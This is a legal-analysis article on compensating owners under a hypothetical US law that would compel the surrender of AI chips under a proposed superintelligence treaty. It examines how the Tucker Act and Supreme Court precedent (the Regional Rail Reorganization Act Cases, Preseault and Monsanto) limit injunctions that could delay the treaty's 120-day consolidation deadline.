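# Compensation Clauses and the Tucker Act: Protecting a Compelled AI Chip Surrender Law from Injunctions

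## What is compelled chip surrender, and who would have to be paid?

Compelled chip surrender is the legally required handover of the specialized processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The idea comes from proposals for an international treaty to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Several proposals would control AI by controlling the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can find and count. Companies, universities and a few individuals own much of that hardware. If the United States joined such a treaty, Congress would have to pass a law requiring those owners to give up their chips, move them or open them to inspectors, and the Constitution would oblige the government to pay for whatever it took.

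As of December 2026, no treaty or American statute compels anyone to surrender AI chips. The most detailed text available is a model agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want governments to postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

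### What the draft agreement would require

In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a new Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections. Article V, on chip consolidation, contains most of the provisions that affect owners. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a common data-center chip. Chips count together if they sit in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over a network. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so three servers in one building are covered but two, with exactly 16 chips, are not. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Ten of Nvidia's H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, are enough.

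Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the duty would reach well past the big AI companies but would rarely affect people's homes. The technical body's director-general could lower the threshold immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible later threshold. An American law that promised payment would have to allow for a sudden increase in the number of owners it covered.

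Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each government must locate and inventory all covered clusters and consolidate them into facilities it has declared to the technical body. By the same date, it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Any planned transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell parts from them without permission.

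Appendix D, on locating chips, has a slower timetable. Governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by Day 10 and those above 100 by Day 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100, would take until Year 2, which conflicts with the 120 days Article V gives for all covered clusters. A two-year schedule for small owners would ease much of the pressure on the courts, but adopting it by statute would put the United States in breach of the article as written.

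The appendix also describes voluntary programs. Governments could buy chips, pay owners to house them in monitored facilities, offer subsidized electricity, or buy broken chips at a reduced price to destroy them. Scher and colleagues rate these programs as very useful for clusters of around 16 to 100 H100s and of little or no use for the largest ones. The programs could also spare the government lawsuits, since an owner who has agreed to a sale has little to sue over. But they cannot replace compulsion, because some owners will refuse, as Scher and colleagues point out, and even willing participants will not trust each other.

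The draft only briefly covers how the United States would carry any of this out. It cites the statute that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol, and remarks in one sentence that chip centralization "might run through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause". It has no compensation clause, no price schedule and no account of what happens when an owner goes to court.

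Later work has not filled the gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the draft under the same title in conference proceedings in July, and they still concede in the abstract that the political will is missing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper, uses the draft as a working example, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts international proposals of this type at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) offered another model in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argued that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI development.

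The prominent bills in Congress, as their sponsors and reporters describe them, would not make owners give up chips either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to hardware because it would allow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, but a limit on its use would still leave the chips with their owners.

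*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Their summary of the bill mentions neither surrendered hardware nor payment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill, which they unveiled on September 23, would also have the agency work with the State Department toward international agreements. An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on March 25, would stop the construction of new data centers but would not remove chips from existing ones.

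### Four demands on an owner

Most of the draft law is milder than the physical seizure that "surrender" suggests. The government could make four separate demands, and who gets paid depends heavily on which one it makes.

**Destruction** leaves the owner with nothing. Under Article V it applies only to chips that are broken, surplus or otherwise out of service. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying working chips because they think governments can monitor them instead. An earlier version of their notes, If Anyone Builds It's *article v chip consolidation*, mentions that centralizing chips would make them easier to "destroy" if a country kept violating the treaty, but the November 2025 text uses "disable". Under the withdrawal article, however, a country that leaves the agreement must use its 12 months' notice either to send all its covered clusters abroad to approved control or to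 make them permanently inoperable. American owners could therefore lose all their covered clusters if the US government decided to withdraw.

**Transfer of title** means the government becomes the owner. Article V does not require it, and in Appendix D it happens only by purchase. It could still follow a violation, since MIRI lists giving up AI hardware among the penalties the coalition's Executive Council might impose on a country. Congress might also choose government ownership because it makes control easier.

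**Relocation with title kept** would apply to most small owners. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a manageable number of secure facilities, and their owners would keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this "overly onerous", because cloud customers already work that way. But the law would force owners into an arrangement that cloud customers choose.

**Monitoring in place** is the usual treatment for the largest data centers. Those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under private ownership, if the operators can fit them with the necessary security. (The appendix does not give a rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000.) This would often be the lightest demand, but monitoring under Article VII can include resident inspectors, cameras, caps on chip speed and on the bandwidth between chips, and remote shut-off. If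 the technical body decides that it cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. The company would still own the idle chips. Even if the chips keep running, the draft's separate ban on large training runs would stop a developer from using them for the purpose that may have justified buying them.

The largest clusters hold the great majority of the chips, so most of the country's AI computing power would be monitored. The owners who had to hand over chips would mostly be smaller firms and research organizations. A government that destroys working chips or takes title to them should expect to pay. Relocation and monitoring are much less certain to count as takings, and a later section discusses them.

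### How an owner gets paid

The Fifth Amendment ends with the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The government can take property by acquiring, occupying or destroying it, or by regulating it so severely that the effect is the same. The clause covers movable goods as well as land. Just compensation normally means the fair market value on the date of the taking, plus interest if the government pays late.

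The draft's remark about the Takings Clause is slightly imprecise. The clause puts a condition on the government's power to take property, but the authority to collect chips would have to come from an act of Congress. The act could tell the government to file condemnation suits, as it commonly does when it needs land, and a court would set the price. With many clusters and 120 days, Congress would more likely order the handover first and leave owners to sue for payment afterward, in what lawyers call inverse condemnation suits.

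An owner who sues for payment must overcome sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented. This doctrine is hard to reconcile with a constitutional right to be paid, and for much of the nineteenth century an owner's practical recourse was to petition Congress for the money. The Tucker Act of 1887, now 28 U.S.C. § 1491, gives consent to suits for money based on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract with the government. A chip owner's right to payment comes from the Takings Clause, and the act lets the owner sue to enforce it. So an owner could sue even if the surrender law had no compensation clause, or one that paid too little, provided Congress had not withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy. The argument over injunctions depends heavily on this fallback.

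Tucker Act suits go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury. Ordinary federal district courts can hear claims of up to $10,000, but a single H100 cost about three times that in 2025. The owner has six years to file. If the owner proves a taking, the court awards money but does not order the government to stop or to return the chips. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

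The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956. The Treasury uses it to pay final judgments against the United States when no other appropriation covers them. The fund has no overall cap, and Congress does not have to vote again before an owner who wins is paid, but the owner does have to wait, often for years.

### Why a short injunction would matter

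An injunction is a court order that forbids or requires an act, and an owner would seek one before the government takes the chips. Federal district courts around the country can issue injunctions against federal officials because Congress separately consented, in the Administrative Procedure Act, to suits that seek something other than money damages. An owner who wants to keep the chips and, failing that, to get paid for them may thus end up in two different courts. The government keeps the chips if the owner wins a money judgment, but if the owner wins an injunction, the owner keeps them and the treaty obligation goes unmet.

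District courts generally refuse to block a taking when the owner can sue for payment later, a rule the Supreme Court applied in the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases (1974). But a judge needs time to decide whether the rule applies, and may pause the surrender in the meantime. A temporary restraining order issued without first hearing from the government can last 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Together, those 28 days are nearly a quarter of the treaty's 120. A preliminary injunction, which follows notice and argument, lasts until the court decides the case, unless the judge or a higher court lifts it sooner.

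The schedule leaves little room for a court-ordered delay. Scher and colleagues accept that moving chips could take longer than finding them, since the receiving facilities may need to build more capacity, and the smaller clusters are still being moved on Day 100. If a judge issued a restraining order on Day 95 and extended it once, it would run to Day 123.

Such an order would ordinarily protect only the owners who sued. But a single university or startup with an injunction could put the United States in breach, because Article V covers every cluster above the threshold and has no exception for domestic court orders. China would also have to decide whether to believe the US explanation. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and chips that a court had put off limits to inspectors would look much like hidden chips to Beijing. As MIRI describes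 the draft's dispute procedure, Washington would have five days to answer an inquiry, while the first restraining order could last 14.

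## What did the Supreme Court decide in the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases?

In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices allowed Congress to transfer the property of bankrupt railroads to a new company before anyone had worked out what the property was worth. A lower court had blocked the plan because the owners might never receive full payment. The justices lifted the injunction because the owners could sue the United States for any shortfall under the Tucker Act. If owners of AI chips asked a court to stop a surrender law, the government would probably cite this decision first. The decision built on two earlier cases, one about when the government has to pay and one about what a court should do if the government has not yet paid.

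### The older rule

The Supreme Court dealt with the timing of payment in *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway Company* (1890). Congress had given the railway a right of way across Cherokee land in what is now Oklahoma. Referees appointed by the President set the price at $93 a mile for the main line and $36 a mile for a branch. The Cherokee Nation put the value at $500 a mile, denied that Congress could take its land without its consent, and asked for an injunction.

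The justices rejected the claim to sovereignty and refused the injunction. They held that the Constitution does not require payment before the land is occupied, but that the owner must already have a "reasonable, certain, and adequate provision for obtaining compensation". The law met that standard because the railway had to deposit double the referees' award with a court before starting work, and the Cherokee Nation kept title until it was paid the sum a court finally set. The railway might still have gone bankrupt before then, but the justices thought it impracticable to require absolute certainty of payment.

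In *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a Tucker Act suit as sufficient, even without a deposit. Kincaid owned a 160-acre farm in the path of the Boeuf Floodway, a channel ten to twenty miles wide that would carry excess water from the Mississippi. He argued that the government had to buy or condemn the right to flood his land before it began building. The trial court agreed and stopped work on the entire floodway, a roughly ten-year project, to protect a farm that Kincaid valued at $9,000.

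Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, assumed that Kincaid was right about the taking and even that officials were breaking the flood control law by not condemning the land first. Neither point helped Kincaid, because the only illegality he alleged was the failure to pay, and he could recover the same amount under the Tucker Act. In a footnote, Brandeis added that courts should be cautious about delaying important public work even where the right to money is less clear. That footnote would help a government facing a treaty deadline. But Kincaid had conceded that the law was valid and that it allowed officials to take his land, and an owner fighting to keep a cluster of chips would be unlikely to concede either.

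### The Rail Act

By the end of 1973, eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were in bankruptcy. The largest, Penn Central, had 20,000 miles of track, served 55 percent of the country's manufacturing plants, and had lost about $851 million since mid-1970. Congress wanted to combine the useful parts of these railroads into one profitable system. Ordinary railroad bankruptcy law provided no way to do this, so Congress passed the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 (the Rail Act), which took effect on January 2, 1974.

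The act created a government corporation, the United States Railway Association (USRA), to draw up a Final System Plan listing the property to be transferred. The plan would take effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days of session. A new private company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation (Conrail), would then deposit its stock and other securities with a Special Court of three federal judges. USRA could add up to $500 million in federally guaranteed bonds. Within ten days of the deposit, the Special Court had to order the railroads' trustees to hand over the property, and the act barred every court from enjoining the transfer.

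The Special Court would decide whether the price had been fair only after the handover. If the price was too low, the court could redistribute the securities among the railroads, order Conrail to issue more, or enter a judgment against Conrail, but not against the United States.

Until the plan took effect, a railroad could not end a service or abandon a line without USRA's permission, and a state or local transportation authority could block either step by raising a reasonable objection.

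Penn Central's main creditors and its sole shareholder sued, as did the trustee of the New Haven, another bankrupt railroad, which held Penn Central bonds. They alleged two takings. What the courts called the "erosion taking" would happen before the handover, because each month that Penn Central was forced to operate at a loss produced new debts that would rank ahead of its existing ones. The "conveyance taking" would happen at the handover, when the creditors would lose a claim on track and land and receive stock in a company about to take over the same unprofitable business.

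### The injunction

On June 25, 1974, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for the creditors in *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n* (1974). Two of the three judges declined to decide the conveyance taking claim because it was premature: the bankruptcy court, Congress and the Special Court all had decisions to make before any property was transferred. The third, Judge Fullam, thought many of the questions about the conveyance were ready for decision, because the transfer was certain unless the bankruptcy court rejected the act's process as unfair. All three agreed that the court should decide the erosion taking claim without waiting, because Penn Central was already losing money.

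At the hearing, the government's lawyers had conceded that if the losses grew large enough to count as a taking, the act would be unconstitutional as to these creditors unless they could sue for the money in the Court of Claims, the predecessor of today's Court of Federal Claims. The Rail Act did not mention the Court of Claims, so the judges had to decide what Congress had intended.

The lower-court judges concluded that Congress meant to spend only what the act authorized. Several sections capped federal spending, and another sent all disputes over the plan to the Special Court. During the final House debate, Representative Dan Kuykendall asked for confirmation that nobody could "assess the Congress for the money", and Brock Adams, one of the bill's managers, gave it. Judge Ruggero Aldisert wrote that reading a Tucker Act remedy into the law would be "judicial legislation on a grand, if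 not arrogant, scale".

The court's decree stopped federal officials from enforcing the limits on abandonment where a court found that a railroad had to cut service to protect its owners' constitutional rights. It also forbade USRA to certify a Final System Plan to the Special Court, which had to happen before any conveyance. (A separate order concerned the requirement that bankruptcy laws be uniform nationwide. The Supreme Court later rejected the uniformity challenge to the act as a whole.) The act's ban on enjoining the conveyance did not prevent the decree, because the judges enjoined an earlier step. A similar ban in a surrender law could fail in the same way if a court stopped officials from, for example, designating the facilities that were to receive the chips.

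Three months later, on September 30, the Special Court reached the opposite conclusion in *In re Penn Central Transportation Company* (1974). Judge Henry Friendly held that the Tucker Act remedy was still available and adequate. The Supreme Court then adopted most of his reasoning.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on December 16, 1974. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion began with the Tucker Act, which already covered any claim against the United States "founded upon the Constitution", including a claim for an unpaid taking. The creditors therefore had a remedy before Congress passed the Rail Act, and they would keep it unless Congress had withdrawn it. The district judges had made "the wrong inquiry" by looking for signs that Congress wanted to grant a remedy.

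Once Brennan had framed the issue that way, the act's silence supported the creditors' right to sue, and so supported the government's defense of the act. The spending caps were harder to explain, but Brennan thought they were equally consistent with Congress being so sure it had provided enough money that it never considered a suit for more. The act also required the Special Court to reduce any payment that exceeded the constitutional minimum, which suggests that Congress was more worried about paying too much. Its section on other laws expressly set aside parts of antitrust, bankruptcy and environmental law, but did not list the Tucker Act.

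Brennan resolved the remaining doubt by applying two rules of interpretation. Courts do not lightly find that a new law has implicitly repealed an old one, and they prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional. He also relied on Lynch v. United States (1934), in which Congress had unconstitutionally canceled the government's obligations under certain insurance policies. The Court held in Lynch that the policyholders could still sue because Congress had not separately and clearly abolished their remedy. Brennan concluded that the Rail Act was at most ambiguous, and that an ambiguous law does not withdraw the Tucker Act remedy.

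Brock Adams, who had reassured Kuykendall in the House, also spoke at the Supreme Court on behalf of 36 members of Congress. A justice asked whether the creditors could use the Tucker Act if the erosion went on too long. "Of course," Adams replied. "We did not repeal the Tucker Act."

The remedy also applied to the conveyance taking, which had become ready for decision since the district court's ruling. If the Conrail securities and other benefits fell short of just compensation, the owners could sue for the difference in cash. Brennan briefly answered the objections to this remedy. He reasoned that interest would make up for the delay, that the difficulty of valuing a railroad did not make the remedy inadequate, and that the courts could rely on the good faith of the United States to pay its judgments.

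The creditors also argued that due process entitled them to a ruling on fairness before they lost the property. Brennan acknowledged that this might have been "a troublesome problem" without the Tucker Act, but with it the creditors would eventually be fully compensated. He added that a full review before the conveyance might delay it until it was too late to deal with the rail crisis, and held that owners who were sure of fair value with interest could ask for nothing more.

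In this passage, the majority treats urgency as a reason to let the transfer go ahead before the price is settled, which makes it the most useful passage in the opinion for a government that has to move chips by a fixed date. The majority allowed the railroads' conveyance even though all the parties agreed that it would be irreversible in practice.

### The dissents

Justice William O. Douglas compared the Rail Act to a fraudulent conveyance, in which a debtor transfers assets to keep them from creditors. He expected Conrail's stock to be nearly worthless. A judgment against Conrail could not fix that, because it would only reduce the value of the stock the creditors were receiving. In his view, the act took property without any assurance of just compensation.

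Douglas did not accept that the Tucker Act could provide that assurance. Congress had set up a special court with short deadlines and limited appeals, and he thought a second round of litigation in the Court of Claims would be "quite an odd appendage". The congressional committees had estimated the act's cost in detail without mentioning any such liability. He believed that members who had voted for about $1 billion would be amazed to learn that the government might owe $10 billion or $12 billion more. He also pointed out that courts usually uphold a constitutionally doubtful law by reading it narrowly, whereas the majority had upheld this one by adding an expense that Congress had tried to avoid.

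He also noted that the Court of Claims could not enforce its own judgments, and that any award above $100,000 needed special action by Congress. That objection has lost its force, because the Judgment Fund now pays large awards without a new vote by Congress. Justice Potter Stewart also dissented, mainly because he agreed with Douglas about the Tucker Act.

Douglas was probably closer than the majority to what many members of Congress believed in 1973. The exchange between Kuykendall and Adams is hard to read as anything but a promise that taxpayers' costs were limited. But the majority's test does not depend on what members expected to spend. If Congress caps payments for surrendered chips and doesn't mention the Tucker Act, owners can probably still sue for the rest, so the cap will not limit what the government owes. If Congress makes the cap binding by barring those suits from the Court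 of Federal Claims, it gives owners a strong argument for the injunction that its drafters would have wanted to prevent.

### Preseault and "low cost"

In *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied the test from the railroad decision to landowners who were not involved in a bankruptcy. A 1983 law allowed cities and private groups to turn disused railroad lines into recreational trails. Many railroads had only a right to run trains over other people's land, and under state law that right often ended when the railroad abandoned the line. The 1983 law prevented this by not counting a trail as abandonment, since trains might one day return.

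The Preseaults owned land beside an unused rail line in Vermont and claimed that the strip of land under it should return to them. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, instead approved transferring the strip to the city of Burlington for a trail. The couple argued that the law was unconstitutional because it took their property without compensation.

The Preseaults had better evidence than the railroad creditors that Congress did not intend to pay. Committee members had described the program as "low cost" and had removed most of the items that would require federal spending. One section of the law allowed payments only to the extent that Congress had appropriated money in advance. The Preseaults argued that Congress could not have authorized any trail that would lead to an unbudgeted claim.

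Brennan, again writing for the Court, rejected each point. Congress withdraws the Tucker Act remedy only if it shows an "unambiguous intention" to do so, a phrase he took from Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), and a general wish to save money was not enough. The limit on appropriations applied to payments under the trails law itself, such as money for markers and scenic routes. A takings claim arises under the Constitution and is paid from the Judgment Fund. The trails law did not have to promise compensation, because the Tucker Act already serves as an implied promise to pay for any taking that Congress authorizes. The Court held that the Preseaults had to try a Tucker Act suit first, and it did not decide whether they had lost any property.

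The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (1989) took a similar position, arguing that Congress had not repealed the Preseaults' Tucker Act remedy. Government lawyers had also defended the act in the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases by insisting that the creditors could sue the United States for compensation. Lawyers defending a surrender law would have to make the same argument. They could still deny that a particular owner had suffered a taking, but they could not easily tell one court that the owner had a Tucker Act remedy and another that Congress had withdrawn it.

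Lower courts still use the test. In *Cardiosom v. US*, for example, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit cited *Preseault* for the rule that Congress must be unambiguous when it takes away a court's existing power to hear claims against the government. Some detailed compensation schemes have still displaced the Tucker Act, as a later section explains.

### How long it took

The fight over the price went on for years after the Supreme Court's decision, and the railroads barely survived long enough for the transfer. In February 1975, the Office of Management and Budget warned the President in *Enrolled Bill S. 281* (1975) that Penn Central would run out of money and shut down by the end of the month. It recommended a bill that added $347 million to the grants and loan guarantees available to bankrupt railroads in the region. USRA sent Congress its *Final System Plan* (1975) on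 July 26, 1975, the day it was due. The transfer took place in 1976.

Congress also changed what the railroads received. Under the later version of the law, *45 USC 743*, the deposit for their property included "certificates of value" from USRA as well as Conrail's securities, so the owners did not have to rely entirely on Conrail's success or on a Tucker Act suit.

The Special Court then spent years on the valuation. The government and Penn Central settled in November 1980, valuing the company's property at $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*. But litigation continued after the settlement. The Special Court's *Matter of Valuation Proceedings* (1981) is dated November 24, 1981, and the judges were still dealing with requests for reconsideration in January 1982, eight years after the Rail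 Act took effect.

The settlement gives some idea of who was right about the cost. Penn Central had contributed about 80 percent of the transferred property, according to a White House memo in the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Carter briefing on Penn Central settlement* (1980). Its share alone was worth nearly three times the $500 million in guaranteed bonds that Congress had set aside for all the railroads, but far less than the $10 billion or $12 billion that Douglas feared.

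For a chip surrender law, the months before the reversal matter more than the years after it. Nearly six months passed between the district court's ruling and the Supreme Court's. The delay did little harm in 1974, because USRA had until the following July to finish its plan and had nothing to certify in the meantime. The draft chip treaty, however, allows only 120 days for the whole consolidation. If a court blocked collection on the first day and the appeal took as long as it did in 1974, the United States would miss the deadline by more than seven weeks, even though it won the appeal.

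An early lawsuit could reduce that risk. The Supreme Court decided the main questions about the conveyance before USRA had chosen which property to transfer, because the transfer was virtually certain. It left valuation for later. Chip owners could likewise challenge a surrender law soon after Congress passed it, and the government would have good reason to welcome a test case if Congress acted well before the treaty took effect.

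### How far the decision applies to chips

Like the Rail Act, a surrender law would require private owners to give up property on the government's schedule, before anyone could determine its full value, and any payment the law provided might be too small. Chip owners could also suffer both kinds of loss. Under the draft treaty, they would need approval to transfer their hardware, so a company might have to hold chips it could neither use as planned nor sell while newer models reduced their value. This loss would be much like the erosion taking. The handover would correspond to the conveyance taking, at least if the government acquired or destroyed the chips.

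The biggest difference is that Congress passed the Rail Act under its bankruptcy power. A court can already adjust the claims of a bankrupt company's creditors without their consent, provided they receive what those claims are worth. A solvent cloud company or university has not put its assets under a bankruptcy court's control. This difference especially affects the form of payment. Brennan found it "extremely questionable" that the owners would be entitled to all their compensation in cash even in an ordinary taking, but he did not decide the point. If Congress offered chip owners government bonds or free computing time at a monitored facility, the railroad case would provide some support but no firm precedent.

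The railroad creditors also did not want to keep running trains. They wanted to sell the assets sooner than the Rail Act allowed, and Brennan relied on this when he rejected their due process claim. An AI developer would want to keep using its chips and might argue that no later payment could replace a year of research. Kincaid and the Preseaults wanted to keep control of their land and still could not stop the government, so the rule about injunctions does not depend on an owner's willingness to sell. But those cases did not decide whether an unwilling owner should get a hearing before the taking. The railroad creditors could argue in the bankruptcy courts that the whole scheme was unfair, and the act gave them the Special Court to review the price. A chip law that provided no hearing at all would be harder to defend.

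Finally, the Tucker Act remedy covers only takings that Congress has authorized. Brennan put this point in a footnote to the railroad opinion because nobody doubted that the Rail Act authorized the transfer. With chips, authorization could be in doubt. If the technical body's director-general used the emergency power to lower the size threshold, and American officials then collected clusters that the statute did not cover, the owners could argue that Congress had never approved the taking and that the Court of Federal Claims could not award compensation for it. If they succeeded, the government would lose its best answer to a request for an injunction. Congress could avoid this by writing the statute to cover any lower threshold the treaty allows.

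## What did Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto add?

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule about injunctions in a single sentence. In substance, a court may not stop a taking if it serves a public use, the law authorizes it, and the owner can sue the government for compensation afterward. Government lawyers defending a chip surrender law would probably quote that sentence.

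Unlike the railroads, Monsanto was solvent and wanted to keep its secret research data, which would lose its value once competitors could use it. The pesticide law it challenged also had its own procedure for paying owners. The Supreme Court held that owners had to use that procedure first and could then sue for anything it failed to cover. The case is therefore the leading example of a compensation scheme backed by a Tucker Act suit.

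### The pesticide law

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the government before selling it and to submit test data on the product's effects on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data, which it guarded closely because the data helped it develop other products and would have helped its competitors too.

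The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over the program in 1970, could use the data in two ways that worried Monsanto. It could rely on Monsanto's tests instead of requiring new ones when a competitor applied to register a similar product. It could also release the data to the public.

Congress first wrote rules for this in 1972. A later applicant had to offer to pay the company whose data it relied on, and the EPA set the price if the two could not agree. But companies could designate data as trade secrets, which the EPA could not disclose or use for a competitor without consent. Companies claimed this protection for basic health and safety data, and several courts agreed. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985).

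In 1978 Congress ended the trade secret exemption for health, safety and environmental data. Data on new active ingredients registered after September 30, 1978 stayed exclusive for ten years. The EPA could immediately use most other data to review a competitor's application, but for 15 years after the original submission the competitor had to offer payment. Data submitted before 1970 was free to use.

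Congress also took the job of setting prices away from the EPA. The competitor now made an offer directly to the data's owner. If they had not agreed on a price, or on a way to reach one, within 90 days, either could ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision was final unless someone showed fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. An owner who refused to take part forfeited payment for that use of the data, and a competitor who refused lost the registration. The law barred the EPA from delaying registrations while the parties settled the price. A chip law with a treaty deadline would need a similar provision.

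The law provided no payment at all for releasing data to the public.

### More than a year under an injunction

Monsanto sued in a federal district court in Missouri and won. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Monsanto Co. v. Acting Adm'r, EPA* (1983), the judge ruled on April 19 that the EPA was taking Monsanto's property, partly for the private benefit of its competitors, and that the law gave arbitrators no standards for setting a fair price. The judge thought a Tucker Act suit would not help because Congress had meant the statutory payment to be the only one, and because Monsanto would have to return to the Court of Claims repeatedly as the EPA used its data. The court permanently barred the EPA from carrying out the provisions on data use and disclosure, which stopped the program even though other federal courts had upheld those provisions.

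The government asked for a stay, an order suspending the injunction during the appeal. Justice Harry Blackmun refused in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1983). He thought the injunction would only cause some delay, because the EPA could still register products whose makers had done their own tests or had permission to use someone else's. But suspending it could do permanent damage, since Monsanto's secrets "could not be made secret again" even if the company won. He also noted that the government had waited more than seven weeks to apply, which weakened its claim of urgency.

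Eleven months later, Blackmun wrote the opinion that ended the injunction. By then the injunction had been in force for more than a year, over three times as long as the draft treaty allows for the entire chip consolidation.

The government did better with the next injunction. Thirteen large pesticide firms had sued separately in New York, and on August 7, 1984 the district judge blocked the data-use provisions again. The government asked the judge for a stay within nine days and went to the Supreme Court in September. In its application in *Ruckelshaus v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products, Co* (1984), the Justice Department said that three injunctions in that case, plus the one in *Monsanto*, had frustrated the law since 1978. The justices granted the stay without giving reasons in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1984). *Monsanto* itself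 had by then weakened the firms' case, so the government's speed was probably not the only reason it did better.

A government collecting chips would have to act even faster. It would have a stronger argument about harm than the EPA had in 1983, because missing a treaty deadline could hurt the United States more than some late registrations would. It could also reduce the risk of permanent harm to owners by relocating the chips first, since a court can order relocated chips returned, and destroying them only after the appeals were over.

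### What the justices held

The U.S. Supreme Court first held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets to the extent that state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. Owners can sell trade secrets or put them in a trust, much like physical goods. The EPA argued that FIFRA had overridden any rights Monsanto had under Missouri law. Blackmun replied that if Congress could do that, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

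Whether the EPA had taken the property depended on when Monsanto submitted it. To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, the Court usually considers the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested. In this case, the expectations settled the matter:

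- **Before October 22, 1972**, FIFRA did not promise secrecy for test data. Blackmun thought that a company in such a closely regulated industry should have known that the government might later decide to disclose it. There was no taking.
- **From October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978**, the law promised that the EPA would not disclose trade secrets or use them for competitors. Breaking that promise would be a taking, unless arbitration fully made up for the loss.
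- **After September 30, 1978**, companies knew what the EPA could do with their data and submitted it anyway, in exchange for permission to sell their products. There was no taking.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from the holding on the pre-1972 data. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. She thought this gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision, which carried no penalty unless the discloser intended fraud. She was also "frankly puzzled" that the majority relied on the industry being heavily regulated, because the 1972 amendments had not reduced that regulation. She would have held that publishing the pre-1972 data was a taking, and sent the question of the EPA's internal use back to the trial court.

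Chip owners could use her argument if the government claimed that anyone investing in AI should have expected tighter rules. They could also distinguish their case from the holding on data submitted after 1978, because a pesticide company gives up its data to get a license, while a chip owner would get no license for surrendering a cluster. Congress could warn that anyone who buys chips after a certain date might have to give them up, but unless it offered something in exchange, the warning would be a weaker defense than the EPA had.

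O'Connor agreed with the majority that the injunction was wrong. Justice Byron White took no part in the case, so the vote on that point was eight to zero, whereas two justices had dissented in the railroad case.

### The three conditions

The public-use condition should be easy for a chip law to meet. The trial judge had thought that helping Monsanto's competitors was a private purpose. The justices required only a "conceivable public character", and found it in Congress's aims of avoiding duplicate research and increasing competition. Monsanto argued that the law would make competition harder. Blackmun answered that such arguments should be made to Congress, because a court asks only whether the purpose is legitimate and whether Congress could rationally have believed that the law would serve it. A chip owner who argued in court that superintelligence was distant, or that China would cheat,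 would probably get the same answer. The public does not have to use the property, so storing or destroying chips could qualify as public use.

The law must also authorize the taking. Blackmun resolved this point in one sentence of a footnote, because FIFRA spelled out what the EPA could do with the data. A chip law should be just as specific about each demand it makes on owners, because permission to inspect a cluster does not clearly cover moving it, and permission to move it does not clearly cover destroying it. The law should also specify which American official gives the order. A later section covers seizures that go beyond what the statute allows.

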